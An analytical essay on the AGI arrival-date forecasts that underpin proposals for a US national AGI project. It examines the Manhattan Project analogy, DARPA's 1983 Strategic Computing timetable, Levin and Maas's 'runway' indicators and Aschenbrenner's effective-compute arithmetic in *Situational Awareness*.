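# Timeline premises behind proposals for US national AGI projects

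## What a national AGI project is and what the case for one assumes

A national AGI project is a program that a government runs, funds or coordinates to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually before a rival country does. Since 2024, a congressional commission, company leaders, essayists and the White House have argued for such a program in the United States, or for something close to one. They have often compared it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison is mainly about urgency, which would make little sense if AGI were decades away. Supporters must therefore think AGI could come fairly soon, and the strength of their case depends a good deal on where that belief came from.

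### AGI, superintelligence and arrival dates

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, require at least human level in every cognitive domain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require at least the level of the most competent humans in every domain, a much stricter standard. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) offers no definition of its own, on the grounds that the term is contested, and instead includes a table of existing definitions. An AI that equals an ordinary worker at every task will exist no later than one that equals the best specialist at every task, and perhaps years earlier, so two people can agree about the pace of progress and still name different years for AGI.

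Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Levin and Maas treat it as close to AGI, because a human-level AI would also have a computer's speed and memory and might then improve itself quickly. Many arguments that mention AGI are really about superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for a military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that with AGI, a country might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from developing it first. In autumn 2026, the US administration began using "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. This second meaning is confusing, and the news site Common Dreams had to tell readers of *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* which one a Meta executive meant.

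An arrival date is the year by which somebody expects AI to reach a stated level, along with their probability for it, if they give one. "AGI by 2030" could mean a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, and those chances call for different policies.

### What the Manhattan comparison borrows

The Manhattan Project grew out of modest research that began in 1939, amid fears that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The US Army took it over in 1942, and Britain and Canada joined. In August 1945, the United States dropped two of the project's bombs on Japan. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people. It cost nearly $2 billion, more than 90 percent of which went to building factories and producing fissile material.

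People who invoke the Manhattan Project for AI borrow its urgency, known rival, secrecy and single deliverable, but some of these fit AI better than others. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, whereas there is no agreed test for AGI. The project was so secret that Harry Truman did not know of it while he was vice president, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The fear of Germany was sincere, but the Allied investigators who followed the armies into the country found an experimental reactor and nothing near a bomb.

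Levin and Maas think the essential similarities between an AGI project and the Manhattan Project would be massive funding and strategic urgency. Secret support for private companies, spread over many sites, would count as such a project, even without a remote laboratory of sequestered scientists. As a yardstick for funding, they use the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which each took about 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

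*Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an opinion piece in Mint, criticizes the Manhattan Project analogy. It calls the project the polar opposite of AI development because the US government initiated and oversaw all of it, while private companies lead AI development. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The difference in who began the work is real, but it doesn't settle whether the government should take over now. Some advocates want a national project precisely because private companies are in the lead.

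### From a state laboratory to coordination

The term "national project" covers very different arrangements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways the government could create one: nationalizing existing developers, building its own project, or partnering with private companies. The term also covers lighter arrangements.

The form with the most government control is a state laboratory, or a forced merger that amounts to one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, places a single project under direct government control at the extreme end of the range. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something like this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to be in charge, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to pay trillions for chips and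 power. The government might gain most of this control without owning anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which allows a president to compel companies to accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. If a government project took the computing capacity, private developers would have nothing left to train on. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

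Contracts with private companies are a milder, familiar form. Bostrom describes how Lockheed Martin and Boeing build weapons while the government, as their main buyer, places staff in their plants, restricts what they may tell foreigners, and can have its orders filled first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that centralization is not inevitable, because the government, though very likely to involve itself deeply in AGI, can do so through defense contracts and partnerships while several projects keep running. An article in the Hamiltonian Journal calls for such a partnership because the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI platform for science, has no mechanism for bringing in the private companies that build the largest systems.

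An even milder option is for the state to leave the building to others but help with land, electrical power and permits, or with the subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers that Bostrom lists. In the mildest version, the state only coordinates. Bostrom imagines regular meetings between an AGI company and a task force of officials and technical experts, or government representatives placed inside the company.

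Military importance alone does not push a government toward heavy involvement. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives electricity as an example. Every tank and missile depends on it, directly or through the factories that make them, yet private inventors developed it and private firms still supply most of it. According to the essay, the same is true of steel, explosives and computing, where the government is a customer and often not the largest.

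Proposals along this range depend to different degrees on when AGI arrives. A new power line is useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or never, since ordinary AI services and everyone else can use the electricity. A state laboratory is much harder to justify by such uses. So an advocate who starts by arguing for permits and ends by arguing for a crash program has moved from a claim that needs hardly any forecast to one that needs a strong forecast.

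### Four premises

Laid out in full, the argument for a national project runs like this:

1. AGI will arrive by a certain date.
2. Whoever has it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. A rival is trying to build it and is close.
4. A government program would change who gets there first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct their opponents' view similarly. They say people who favor a race assume that AGI is feasible soon, that control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or is likely to. They don't include the premise about the government program, because they ask whether a country should race, not which institution should develop AGI. The case for a national project needs that premise too, since a country could have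 good reason to hurry and still be better off leaving the work to its companies. Forethought finds that pooling all Western computing power in one project would speed the work up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and China might respond by centralizing as well. Its researchers could not say which effect would be larger.

The argument requires all of its premises to be true. Someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about 24 percent. That may be enough to act on if the alternative is domination by an enemy, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. But the premises are not independent. If AI systems come to do AI research themselves, progress may accelerate sharply, which makes an early date and a large advantage more likely together, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe.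 An early date also makes the premise about the government program less likely, because a new program would have less time to make a difference.

Proposals often leave out the date but use language that implies a near one. The commission's November 2024 recommendation speaks of "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability without giving a year. If the goal were to acquire AGI by 2060, the program would sound like a research budget, and "racing" would be the wrong word. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI Memo* (2025) calls for "moonshot" programs so that America wins an AGI competition with China, which implies a finish near enough for programs begun now to affect it. A proposal can also take its date from someone else's forecast. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) opens by stating that private American laboratories believe they are about to develop superintelligence,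 and comments that they could be right. This forecast is vague and comes from the companies selling the technology. It may still be right, but a reader who wants to check the case for the project has to check it.

### The useful window of dates

An example with invented numbers shows how the date and the program interact. Suppose that a program takes 18 months to set up, delivers nothing during that time, and can then bring AGI forward by 12 months. Suppose also, generously, that it wastes no time once it is set up.

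If AGI would otherwise arrive in one year, the program comes too late, because the government would still be hiring when private companies finished. If AGI is two years away, the program can save six months at most. If it is at least two and a half years away, the program saves the full twelve months.

If AGI is 25 years away, the program could in theory still bring it forward by twelve months, but it could do the same if the government started it ten or even twenty years from now. At Levin and Maas's $80 billion a year, a program that started today would spend about $1.9 trillion before AGI arrived in year 24. If AGI were three years away and the program shortened that to two, it would spend $160 billion. Even the twelve-month saving is doubtful when AGI is 25 years away. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably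 still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was immature and nobody had yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on separately. A distant date may be a reason to fund basic research, or power stations that take a decade to build, but it is not a reason for a crash program.

The case for starting now therefore depends on what would be lost by waiting. The table compares starting today with starting in one year. Its last two columns show the beliefs of two imaginary forecasters, A and B.

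| Years until AGI without a program | Months saved, start today | Months saved, start in a year | Months lost by waiting | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 15% | 10% |
| 2½ | 12 | 0 | 12 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 15% | 30% |
| 25 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 15% | 25% |

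On these numbers, starting this year is better than starting next year only if AGI arrives between 18 months and three and a half years from now. If Congress would not reconsider for five years after saying no, the later limit moves to seven and a half years, because a refusal now would do more harm. A faster set-up makes the earlier limit sooner. Bostrom argues from set-up time for working through ordinary corporations if AGI is near, because company law already exists and a new national or international body could be slow and difficult to build.

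For a saving of twelve months to change who reaches AGI first, the rival's arrival date must also fall between the dates the United States would get there with and without the program. Suppose the United States would take three years without the program and two years with it. If the rival would take two and a half years, the program changes the winner. If the rival would take four years, the United States would win either way, but by more with the program. If the rival would take only 18 months, it would win either way.

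So far this section has treated each date as certain. Suppose someone asks A and B for a single year. A gives even odds of AGI within two and a half years and answers "two and a half"; B's middle estimate is ten years, and B answers "ten". Judged by these answers alone, they disagree completely about the effect of a year's delay, which loses twelve months on A's date and nothing on B's. When calculated from their full beliefs, their expected losses are much closer. A's is 15 percent of 6 months, plus 15 percent of 12, plus 10 percent of 6, or 3.3 months. B's is 10 percent of 6 months plus 15 percent of 12, or 2.4 months.

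A's case for an immediate start has shrunk by almost three quarters, because A sees a 20 percent chance that the program will be too late anyway and a 40 percent chance that waiting a year does no harm. B now has a case where there was none before, because B sees a one-in-four chance of early arrival that the answer "ten" left out. An average of months is a crude measure if coming first by a week is worth as much as coming first by a year. But whatever the measure, a government deciding whether to start now needs to know how much probability falls inside the window, and it can't learn that from "two and a half" or "ten".

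## Forecasts behind earlier US computing programs, 1983 to 2021

In October 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for machines that could see, follow spoken English and reason like human experts. The plan set dates for these abilities, the last in 1993. Those dates have passed, so the plan offers a rare chance to compare an official AI forecast with what happened.

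The plan was for three military systems rather than AGI, and each would need several kinds of machine intelligence to work together. A driverless reconnaissance vehicle would cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. A "pilot's associate" would talk with a fighter pilot and take over routine cockpit work. A battle management system would guess an enemy's intentions, propose responses and explain its reasoning to the commander of an aircraft carrier group.

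### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

The program was partly a response to the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's trade ministry launched in 1982. The ten-year project aimed to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, converse with people in ordinary language, and perform at least 100 million logical inferences (single steps of deduction) per second.

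Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, used the Japanese project as the rationale for his first proposal in September 1982. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the program, describes his argument. Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and Kahn concluded that it wanted to lead the world in computing by the 1990s. Japan had already overtaken American memory-chip makers within a decade, and Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field."

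In Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main threat. Kahn still concentrated on microelectronics, computer design and AI, and still described the proposal as a "fifth generation activity." He also set a target of 100 million inferences per second by 1990, the same speed as Japan's minimum. The published plan covered both defense against "massed forces" and new commercial markets. Since the research agenda changed so little when the main threat changed, it probably did not depend much on either threat. Japan's Fifth Generation project built fast parallel computers, but not the conversing machines that had alarmed Americans.

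### What DARPA scheduled

The plan gave separate goals for vision, speech and written language, by fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Written language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognize crude objects in simple terrain | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Some commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to maps in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, in low noise, adapting to the speaker | Paragraph-length intelligence reports on one subject |
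| 1989 | | 200 words from any speaker, in severe noise | |
| 1990 | Recognize landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Conversation with a user about a planning task |
| 1992 | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker, in moderate noise | |
| 1993 | | | Analysis of streams of text, with explanations, for several users |

According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the program's planners set many of these benchmarks, including the 10,000-word vocabulary, with the three military applications in mind. They had chosen the applications partly by asking what the technology was likely to make possible, so the goals had some technical basis. But a commander's need for a 10,000-word vocabulary was not evidence that a machine would understand that many words by 1992.

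DARPA estimated computing needs by scaling up from laboratory experiments. In one, a robot moving down a corridor stopped after every meter to look around, which took 15 minutes of computing. To move at walking pace, it would have needed about a thousand times as much computing power. A vehicle traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so it would need 15,000 times as much, even if open country were as simple as a corridor. The plan estimated that the vehicle would eventually need a trillion operations per second for vision alone, while affordable machines at the time could perform fewer than 100 million.

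An engineer can use this method to calculate how fast a computer has to be if the existing programs are good enough. These programs weren't, because they could recognize objects only in very narrow settings. Researchers still had to find general methods that could handle shadows, odd angles and half-hidden objects, and nobody could calculate from the corridor experiment how long that would take.

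### Where the dates came from

Kahn had not wanted a timetable. He compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders would have had no reason to go if they had known what they would find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress would not pay for the program without clear military products and dates for measuring progress. Under pressure from Cooper, Kahn agreed to supply the dates on the condition that the plan name no author.

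Roland and Shiman recount that Kahn asked computer scientists around the country, most of them from the community DARPA already supported, where their fields might go in five or ten years with appropriate funding. He told them to stress the possibilities without promising the impossible.

The people asked knew the most about the subject, but they would also receive the money. Even if they all answered honestly, the question encouraged early dates, because a researcher who sees a one-in-five chance of success by 1992 can truthfully call it possible. Once that date appears in an official plan beside a budget, a member of Congress will read it as the date when the machine is due.

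The dates also depended on one another. The vehicle needed new chips, new computers built from those chips, and new vision programs to run on the computers, and a delay in any of these would hold up the rest. According to a July 1983 version of the plan, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs." Roland and Shiman point out that the managers of the three military systems therefore had to start designing around capabilities that did not exist yet. They would miss their dates if they waited for the breakthroughs, but would have an ordinary engineering project if they used existing technology.

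### What the money bought

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the program's first five years. From 1983 to 1993, it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research. Roland and Shiman credit the program with some remarkable technical successes but conclude that it never achieved the promised machine intelligence. Its leaders kept the parts that worked and continued them under the name of high performance computing, but machine intelligence was no longer the goal.

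Later DARPA contests suggest that the plan's dates for the vehicle were much too early. In 2004, DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got stuck after about seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, but they only had to follow a marked route. The plan had called for reconnaissance in changing surroundings 13 years earlier.

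The program cost about $100 million a year, which as a share of the economy was less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak spending. Its result therefore doesn't show what a far larger budget would have done. But a government agency with excellent access to the leading researchers still misjudged the difficulty of the problem by more than a decade, and the threat of a foreign rival did not correct the error.

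### Ready by 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Its final report, in March 2021, called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission meant that troops should have basic digital skills, along with the software and computing infrastructure to use AI throughout their training and operations.

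A readiness target of this kind is a deadline that a government sets for its own work. Setting one requires a forecast that AI will be useful in war, which was safe to predict in 2021, but not a date for AGI. If the Pentagon missed the deadline, the cause would be slow purchasing or poor training, whereas DARPA's vehicle had depended on discoveries that officials could not produce by order.

The commission's spending proposals also did not depend on AGI. It wanted the government to double non-defense spending on AI research every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. That is 40 percent of the $80 billion that Levin and Maas use as a benchmark for a Manhattan-scale effort, and the commission meant to spread it over many agencies and research fields. It also rejected the comparison with the race to the Moon, on the grounds that AI is not a single breakthrough.

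The commission instead based its case for urgency on a forecast about China, warning that the country could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within the next decade if trends did not change. Schmidt had given a faster schedule in a November 2017 speech, saying China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He was largely restating the Chinese government's published ambitions, so his dates were weak evidence of what China would achieve. They also concerned leadership in AI as a whole, and a country can lead in factory robots and face recognition without being close to AGI.

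### The runway

Neither program had a way to tell whether AGI was close enough for a huge budget to matter. Levin and Maas took up that question in 2020. By their account, many AI researchers then expected machines to outperform people within four or five decades, and neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed to fear that the other would surprise it with AGI.

They call the period in which a crash program could work a "runway." A field reaches the runway when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and defined the remaining problems clearly enough for engineers to work on them. By spending heavily, a government could then finish in a few years what would otherwise take a decade or more. They suggest that "a few years" could mean three and a half, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in Apollo.

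This depends on a problem's "surface area," meaning how far people can divide it up. More money speeds up the work if separate teams can solve many parts at the same time, but if each discovery depends on the one before, extra researchers mostly wait. In 1932, nuclear physicists had no such parts to divide among teams, but by 1942 they could assign teams to uranium enrichment, metallurgy and the other tasks of a bomb program.

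Levin and Maas thought AI in 2020 looked more like the physics of the 1930s. People could describe what an AGI would do, but not what mechanisms would produce general intelligence, and researchers had probably not even formulated many of the key questions. Levin and Maas thought a runway most likely lay ahead. They allowed that the field might already be on it, if making systems such as GPT-3 much larger turned out to be enough, or that there might never be one, if a single cheap insight suddenly made AGI possible on existing computers.

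Their evidence that a sprint could not yet produce AGI was largely about behavior. They reasoned that if it could, somebody with money would be acting accordingly. No AI laboratory had raised even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan, and there were no credible rumors of a secret state program.

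### Which signs have appeared

Levin and Maas propose six indicators that the runway is near. They admit that the list is rough and give no thresholds, so deciding whether the indicators are met involves judgment.

The behavior of companies and governments has changed the most. The largest investment the 2020 paper could cite was Microsoft's $1 billion in OpenAI, spread over several years. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. If carried out, the plan would average $125 billion a year, well above the $80 billion yardstick. Governments have also become more nationalistic, as the paper said they might. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and a congressional commission recommended a national project in 2024.

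Progress has also come to depend heavily on capital, another of the six. Training GPT-3 took about $12 million of computing, less than the combined price of one F-35 fighter's missiles and its pilot's helmet. Developers now spend many times that on a single model.

A third indicator is a "production function" for AGI, a formula for predicting how much progress a given amount of computing, data or time will produce. Researchers have part of such a formula. They can predict fairly well how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as they add computing power and data. But there is no agreed formula for getting from those errors to AGI, so a government official still can't find out how many dollars AGI would cost.

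Two more of Levin and Maas's criteria are partly met. The first is having several parallel approaches, so that one dead end does not stop the effort. The Manhattan Project needed this in 1944, when its gun design failed for plutonium and another design was available. AI developers now have several ways to turn computing into ability, such as larger training runs, practice on problems with checkable answers, and more time to reason before answering. But these all build on similar models and could share a weakness. The second criterion is fast feedback. A computer can check code or a mathematical proof in seconds, but testing whether an AI can run a six-month research project may take six months.

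The indicator most central to the idea is an agreed list of sub-problems that, once solved, would add up to AGI. No such list has appeared. It would require an agreed goal, and people still dispute what AGI means.

So the signs about money are much stronger than the signs about understanding. Levin and Maas reasonably treat spending as a clue to what insiders know, but a company may build data centers because customers will pay for AI that falls well short of AGI. Insiders can also be wrong. Levin and Maas give the example of Strategic Computing, in which, they say, DARPA wrongly judged that it was on the runway. They overstate how close that program's goals were to AGI, but DARPA did misjudge its position.

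Judging how soon AGI will arrive from other people's behavior carries a further danger. Levin and Maas expect that a government that believes it can sprint to AGI will assume its rival can too, and may start at once to avoid coming second, even if it is unsure of the science. Its rival could then take this as a sign that AGI is near. Both could end up running crash programs without either having learned anything new about when AGI will arrive.

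Levin and Maas respond to the risk of false starts by arguing that even if nine out of ten sprints were premature, the tenth would make the possibility worth taking seriously. This is a good reason to study the runway but a weaker reason to sprint, since ten sprints of three and a half years each, at $80 billion a year, would cost $2.8 trillion.

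## The forecast of AGI by 2027 and the first calls for a government project, summer 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay series with a rough formula for turning computing power into AGI, which Levin and Maas had lacked. He forecasts AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030, and expects the US government to take charge of the work along the way.

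Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, so he stood to gain if other people shared his forecast. That doesn't make his arithmetic wrong, and most of it rests on public estimates that anyone can check. But he also drew on his own ideas and what he calls "SF-gossip", which readers have to take on trust. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the work useful but warned that it relies on a lot of speculation and projection.

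### Counting orders of magnitude

The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, because it could barely put together a few plausible sentences, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He estimates how much developers increased the inputs between the two models, then asks when they will have increased them by the same factor again. He measures these increases in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so half an order of magnitude is roughly a threefold increase.

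The first input is physical computing power. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, he estimates that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2. Over the previous 15 years, the computation used to train leading systems had roughly tripled each year, mostly because companies spent more.

He adds gains in algorithmic efficiency, which allow the same performance with less computation. In image recognition, these gains cut the computation needed by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. A tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times the computing power, so he combines the two into "effective compute".

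The last input is what he calls "unhobbling", in which developers use tools, longer memory or further training to remove a model's handicaps. For example, a model that has to answer a math problem immediately will do worse than one that can write out its steps. Aschenbrenner expects these changes to turn chatbots into agents that resemble remote workers, able to learn a company's business, use a computer and spend weeks on a project alone. He thinks the gains are about as important as those from the other inputs but too hard to measure on the same scale, so he leaves them out of the sum.

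| Input, in orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Yearly trend | Four years of trend | His range for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | Raw model to chatbot | No number | No number | Chatbot to agent |

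The yearly trends add up to four orders of magnitude, but his best guess is five, the number needed to match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The extra one seems to come from physical computing power, where he calls an increase of two orders of magnitude very likely and three plausible. A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, helps to explain the larger figure. There he counts from 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, rather than from its release in 2023, and reaches three orders of magnitude in about 2028.

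Suppose that AGI does require five orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, and that the clock starts at the end of 2023. The date then depends on growth as follows:

| Growth assumption | Orders of magnitude a year | Date of the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| His best guess (3 from computing power and 2 from algorithms in four years) | 1.25 | End of 2027 |
| Best guess, with algorithmic gains halved | 1 | End of 2028 |
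| Best guess, with growth in computing power halved | 0.875 | September 2029 |
| His yearly trends | 1 | End of 2028 |
| Yearly trends, with either one halved | 0.75 | August 2030 |
| Yearly trends, with both halved | 0.5 | End of 2033 |

Halving one term therefore delays the result by one to almost two years. Even if neither is halved, his own yearly trends put the result a year after 2027.

The effect of halving the gains from unhobbling is harder to calculate, but Aschenbrenner offers a rough conversion for one part of them. GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equates with a few minutes of human work, while millions of tokens would be like several months. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking time made up for one order of magnitude less training. He reasons that if the same held for language models,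 four orders of magnitude more thinking time might be worth three of training. Achieving only half of that gain would mean losing 1.5 orders of magnitude, a delay of 18 months at his yearly trends. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about office or laboratory work.

Aschenbrenner's figure for growth in computing power was, if anything, slightly low. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that training computation grows about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. But his forecasts for computing clusters look high. He expected the largest cluster to need 10 gigawatts of electricity in about 2028 and 100 gigawatts in about 2030, when it would cost more than $1 trillion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends past growth to 2030 and projects that the largest cluster will need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware. Since Aschenbrenner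 thought a cluster of about $100 billion would probably be enough for AGI, this gap weakens his schedule for superintelligence more than his date for AGI.

### A most likely year

Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and says elsewhere that the world is on course for it, but he adds that the error bars are large and never gives a probability. His forecast is for a system that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, but he goes on to describe AGI as automating basically all work that people can do remotely. He argues that automated researchers would quickly solve whatever problems remained, so the broader claim depends on an acceleration that his calculation doesn't cover.

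An addendum to the chapter comes closest to giving a probability. Aschenbrenner used to doubt that AGI would arrive soon, because he saw no reason for this decade to be special. He changed his mind after deciding that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute, not over years. He argues that effective compute is now growing unusually fast and can't keep up that pace, because by about 2030 companies will be near the limit of what they can afford to spend and chips will already be specialized for AI.

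In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude. Five of them pass by the end of 2027, so AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving by then. Three more pass by the end of 2030, bringing the total to 40 percent. If growth then falls to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the end of 2038. The most likely arrival years are still 2024 to 2027, at about 6 percent each.

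Aschenbrenner accepts this kind of result. He says people can reasonably disagree about the median date, but that the single most likely year should fall later this decade or so. This is a much weaker claim than "AGI by 2027", and a government could accept it while thinking AGI by 2027 improbable. It also means that if AGI does not arrive by the forecast date, it could arrive much later. In the table above, growth at half speed reaches the fifth order of magnitude in 2033, but Aschenbrenner expects growth to have slowed further by then.

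### Pupils, exams and data

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny, including that the next jump in effective compute will achieve as much as the last. Researchers have measured the trends in computing power and efficiency over many models and years. But the link between those trends and model capability, which Aschenbrenner compares to a child's progress through school, rests on two steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and he calls the speed of the earlier one unusual.

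He replies that performance on particular tests also improves steadily with scale, and that skeptics keep being proved wrong. When researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5 percent. Machine-learning researchers predicted minimal progress in a survey, but the best score was 50 percent by mid-2022 and over 90 percent two years later. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. These cases are good evidence that people underestimated how well language models would do on exams, but weaker evidence about how well they would do jobs. DARPA's planners, by contrast, had overestimated progress in AI.

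The school comparison hides this difference. A teenager who does well in exams can usually also remember last week's lesson and finish a month-long project. GPT-4 did well in exams but lacked those abilities. It could solve only about 2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is flawed and the models uneven, but he attributes most of the unevenness to hobbling. He points out that Devin, a system that lets a model plan and use tools, raised the score to between 14 and 23 percent. Much of the progress from doing well in exams to being useful at work therefore has to come from unhobbling, the input he couldn't quantify. He also took the PhD, his next stage after high school, from the school system rather than from a measurement.

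He takes the shortage of training data more seriously. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, contains only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but he cites research in which the benefit almost disappears after 16 repetitions. *Slowdown After 2028*, on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It suggests that descriptions of 10,000 churches may look varied but all teach the same thing to a model that is meant to learn what buildings are for.

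Aschenbrenner says there is a very real chance that progress stalls for lack of data. He expects developers to find a way around this, partly because people inside the companies are confident and partly because current models learn so inefficiently, processing a textbook once and quickly where a student would stop, try the exercises and discuss them. He also cites AlphaGo, which learned Go from human experts and then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself.

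The AlphaGo example works best for tasks like Go, in which a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Mathematics and programming include many such tasks, but a remote worker also needs to be able to choose a research topic or run a team, which involve few. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder to whom Aschenbrenner dedicated the essays, later acknowledged in a Reuters article that scaling had plateaued. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* treats this remark as very significant. It weakens Aschenbrenner's forecast less than forecasts that relied on larger training runs alone, because he also counted on new training methods and longer thinking.

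### From AGI to superintelligence

*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that if AI systems could do AI research by the end of 2027, they could produce superintelligence within about a year. Aschenbrenner first estimates how many automated researchers there would be. He assumes that a company has tens of millions of chips, each costing about $1 an hour, and that $1 buys 33,000 tokens, as it did with a version of GPT-4. That gives about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute thinks 6,000 tokens an hour, so the chips could match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He sets aside half of the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million researchers.

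He then assumes that this workforce would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. Efficiency usually improves by half an order of magnitude a year, so it would instead improve by five, another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The argument could therefore hold even if the estimated number of researchers were far off. If each token cost ten times as much, there would still be 10 million researchers.

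The more serious problem is that the automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments. Aschenbrenner agrees this is probably the most important bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury objected that universities have tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers who contribute little to the best models, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that far fewer of them are strong researchers, that most worked on other topics, and that they don't know the companies' unpublished methods. Automated researchers could also avoid bugs and choose their experiments better. Colleagues told him that this alone would save two-thirds to nine-tenths of the computing power on most projects.

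Another objection is that new ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answers that a leading company's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold in four years while algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, so the extra effort seems to make up for the growing difficulty. But by his own estimate of the trend, computing power also grew about a hundredfold over the same period, which he leaves out of this comparison. If much of the gain came from running more and larger experiments, a hundred million researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat it.

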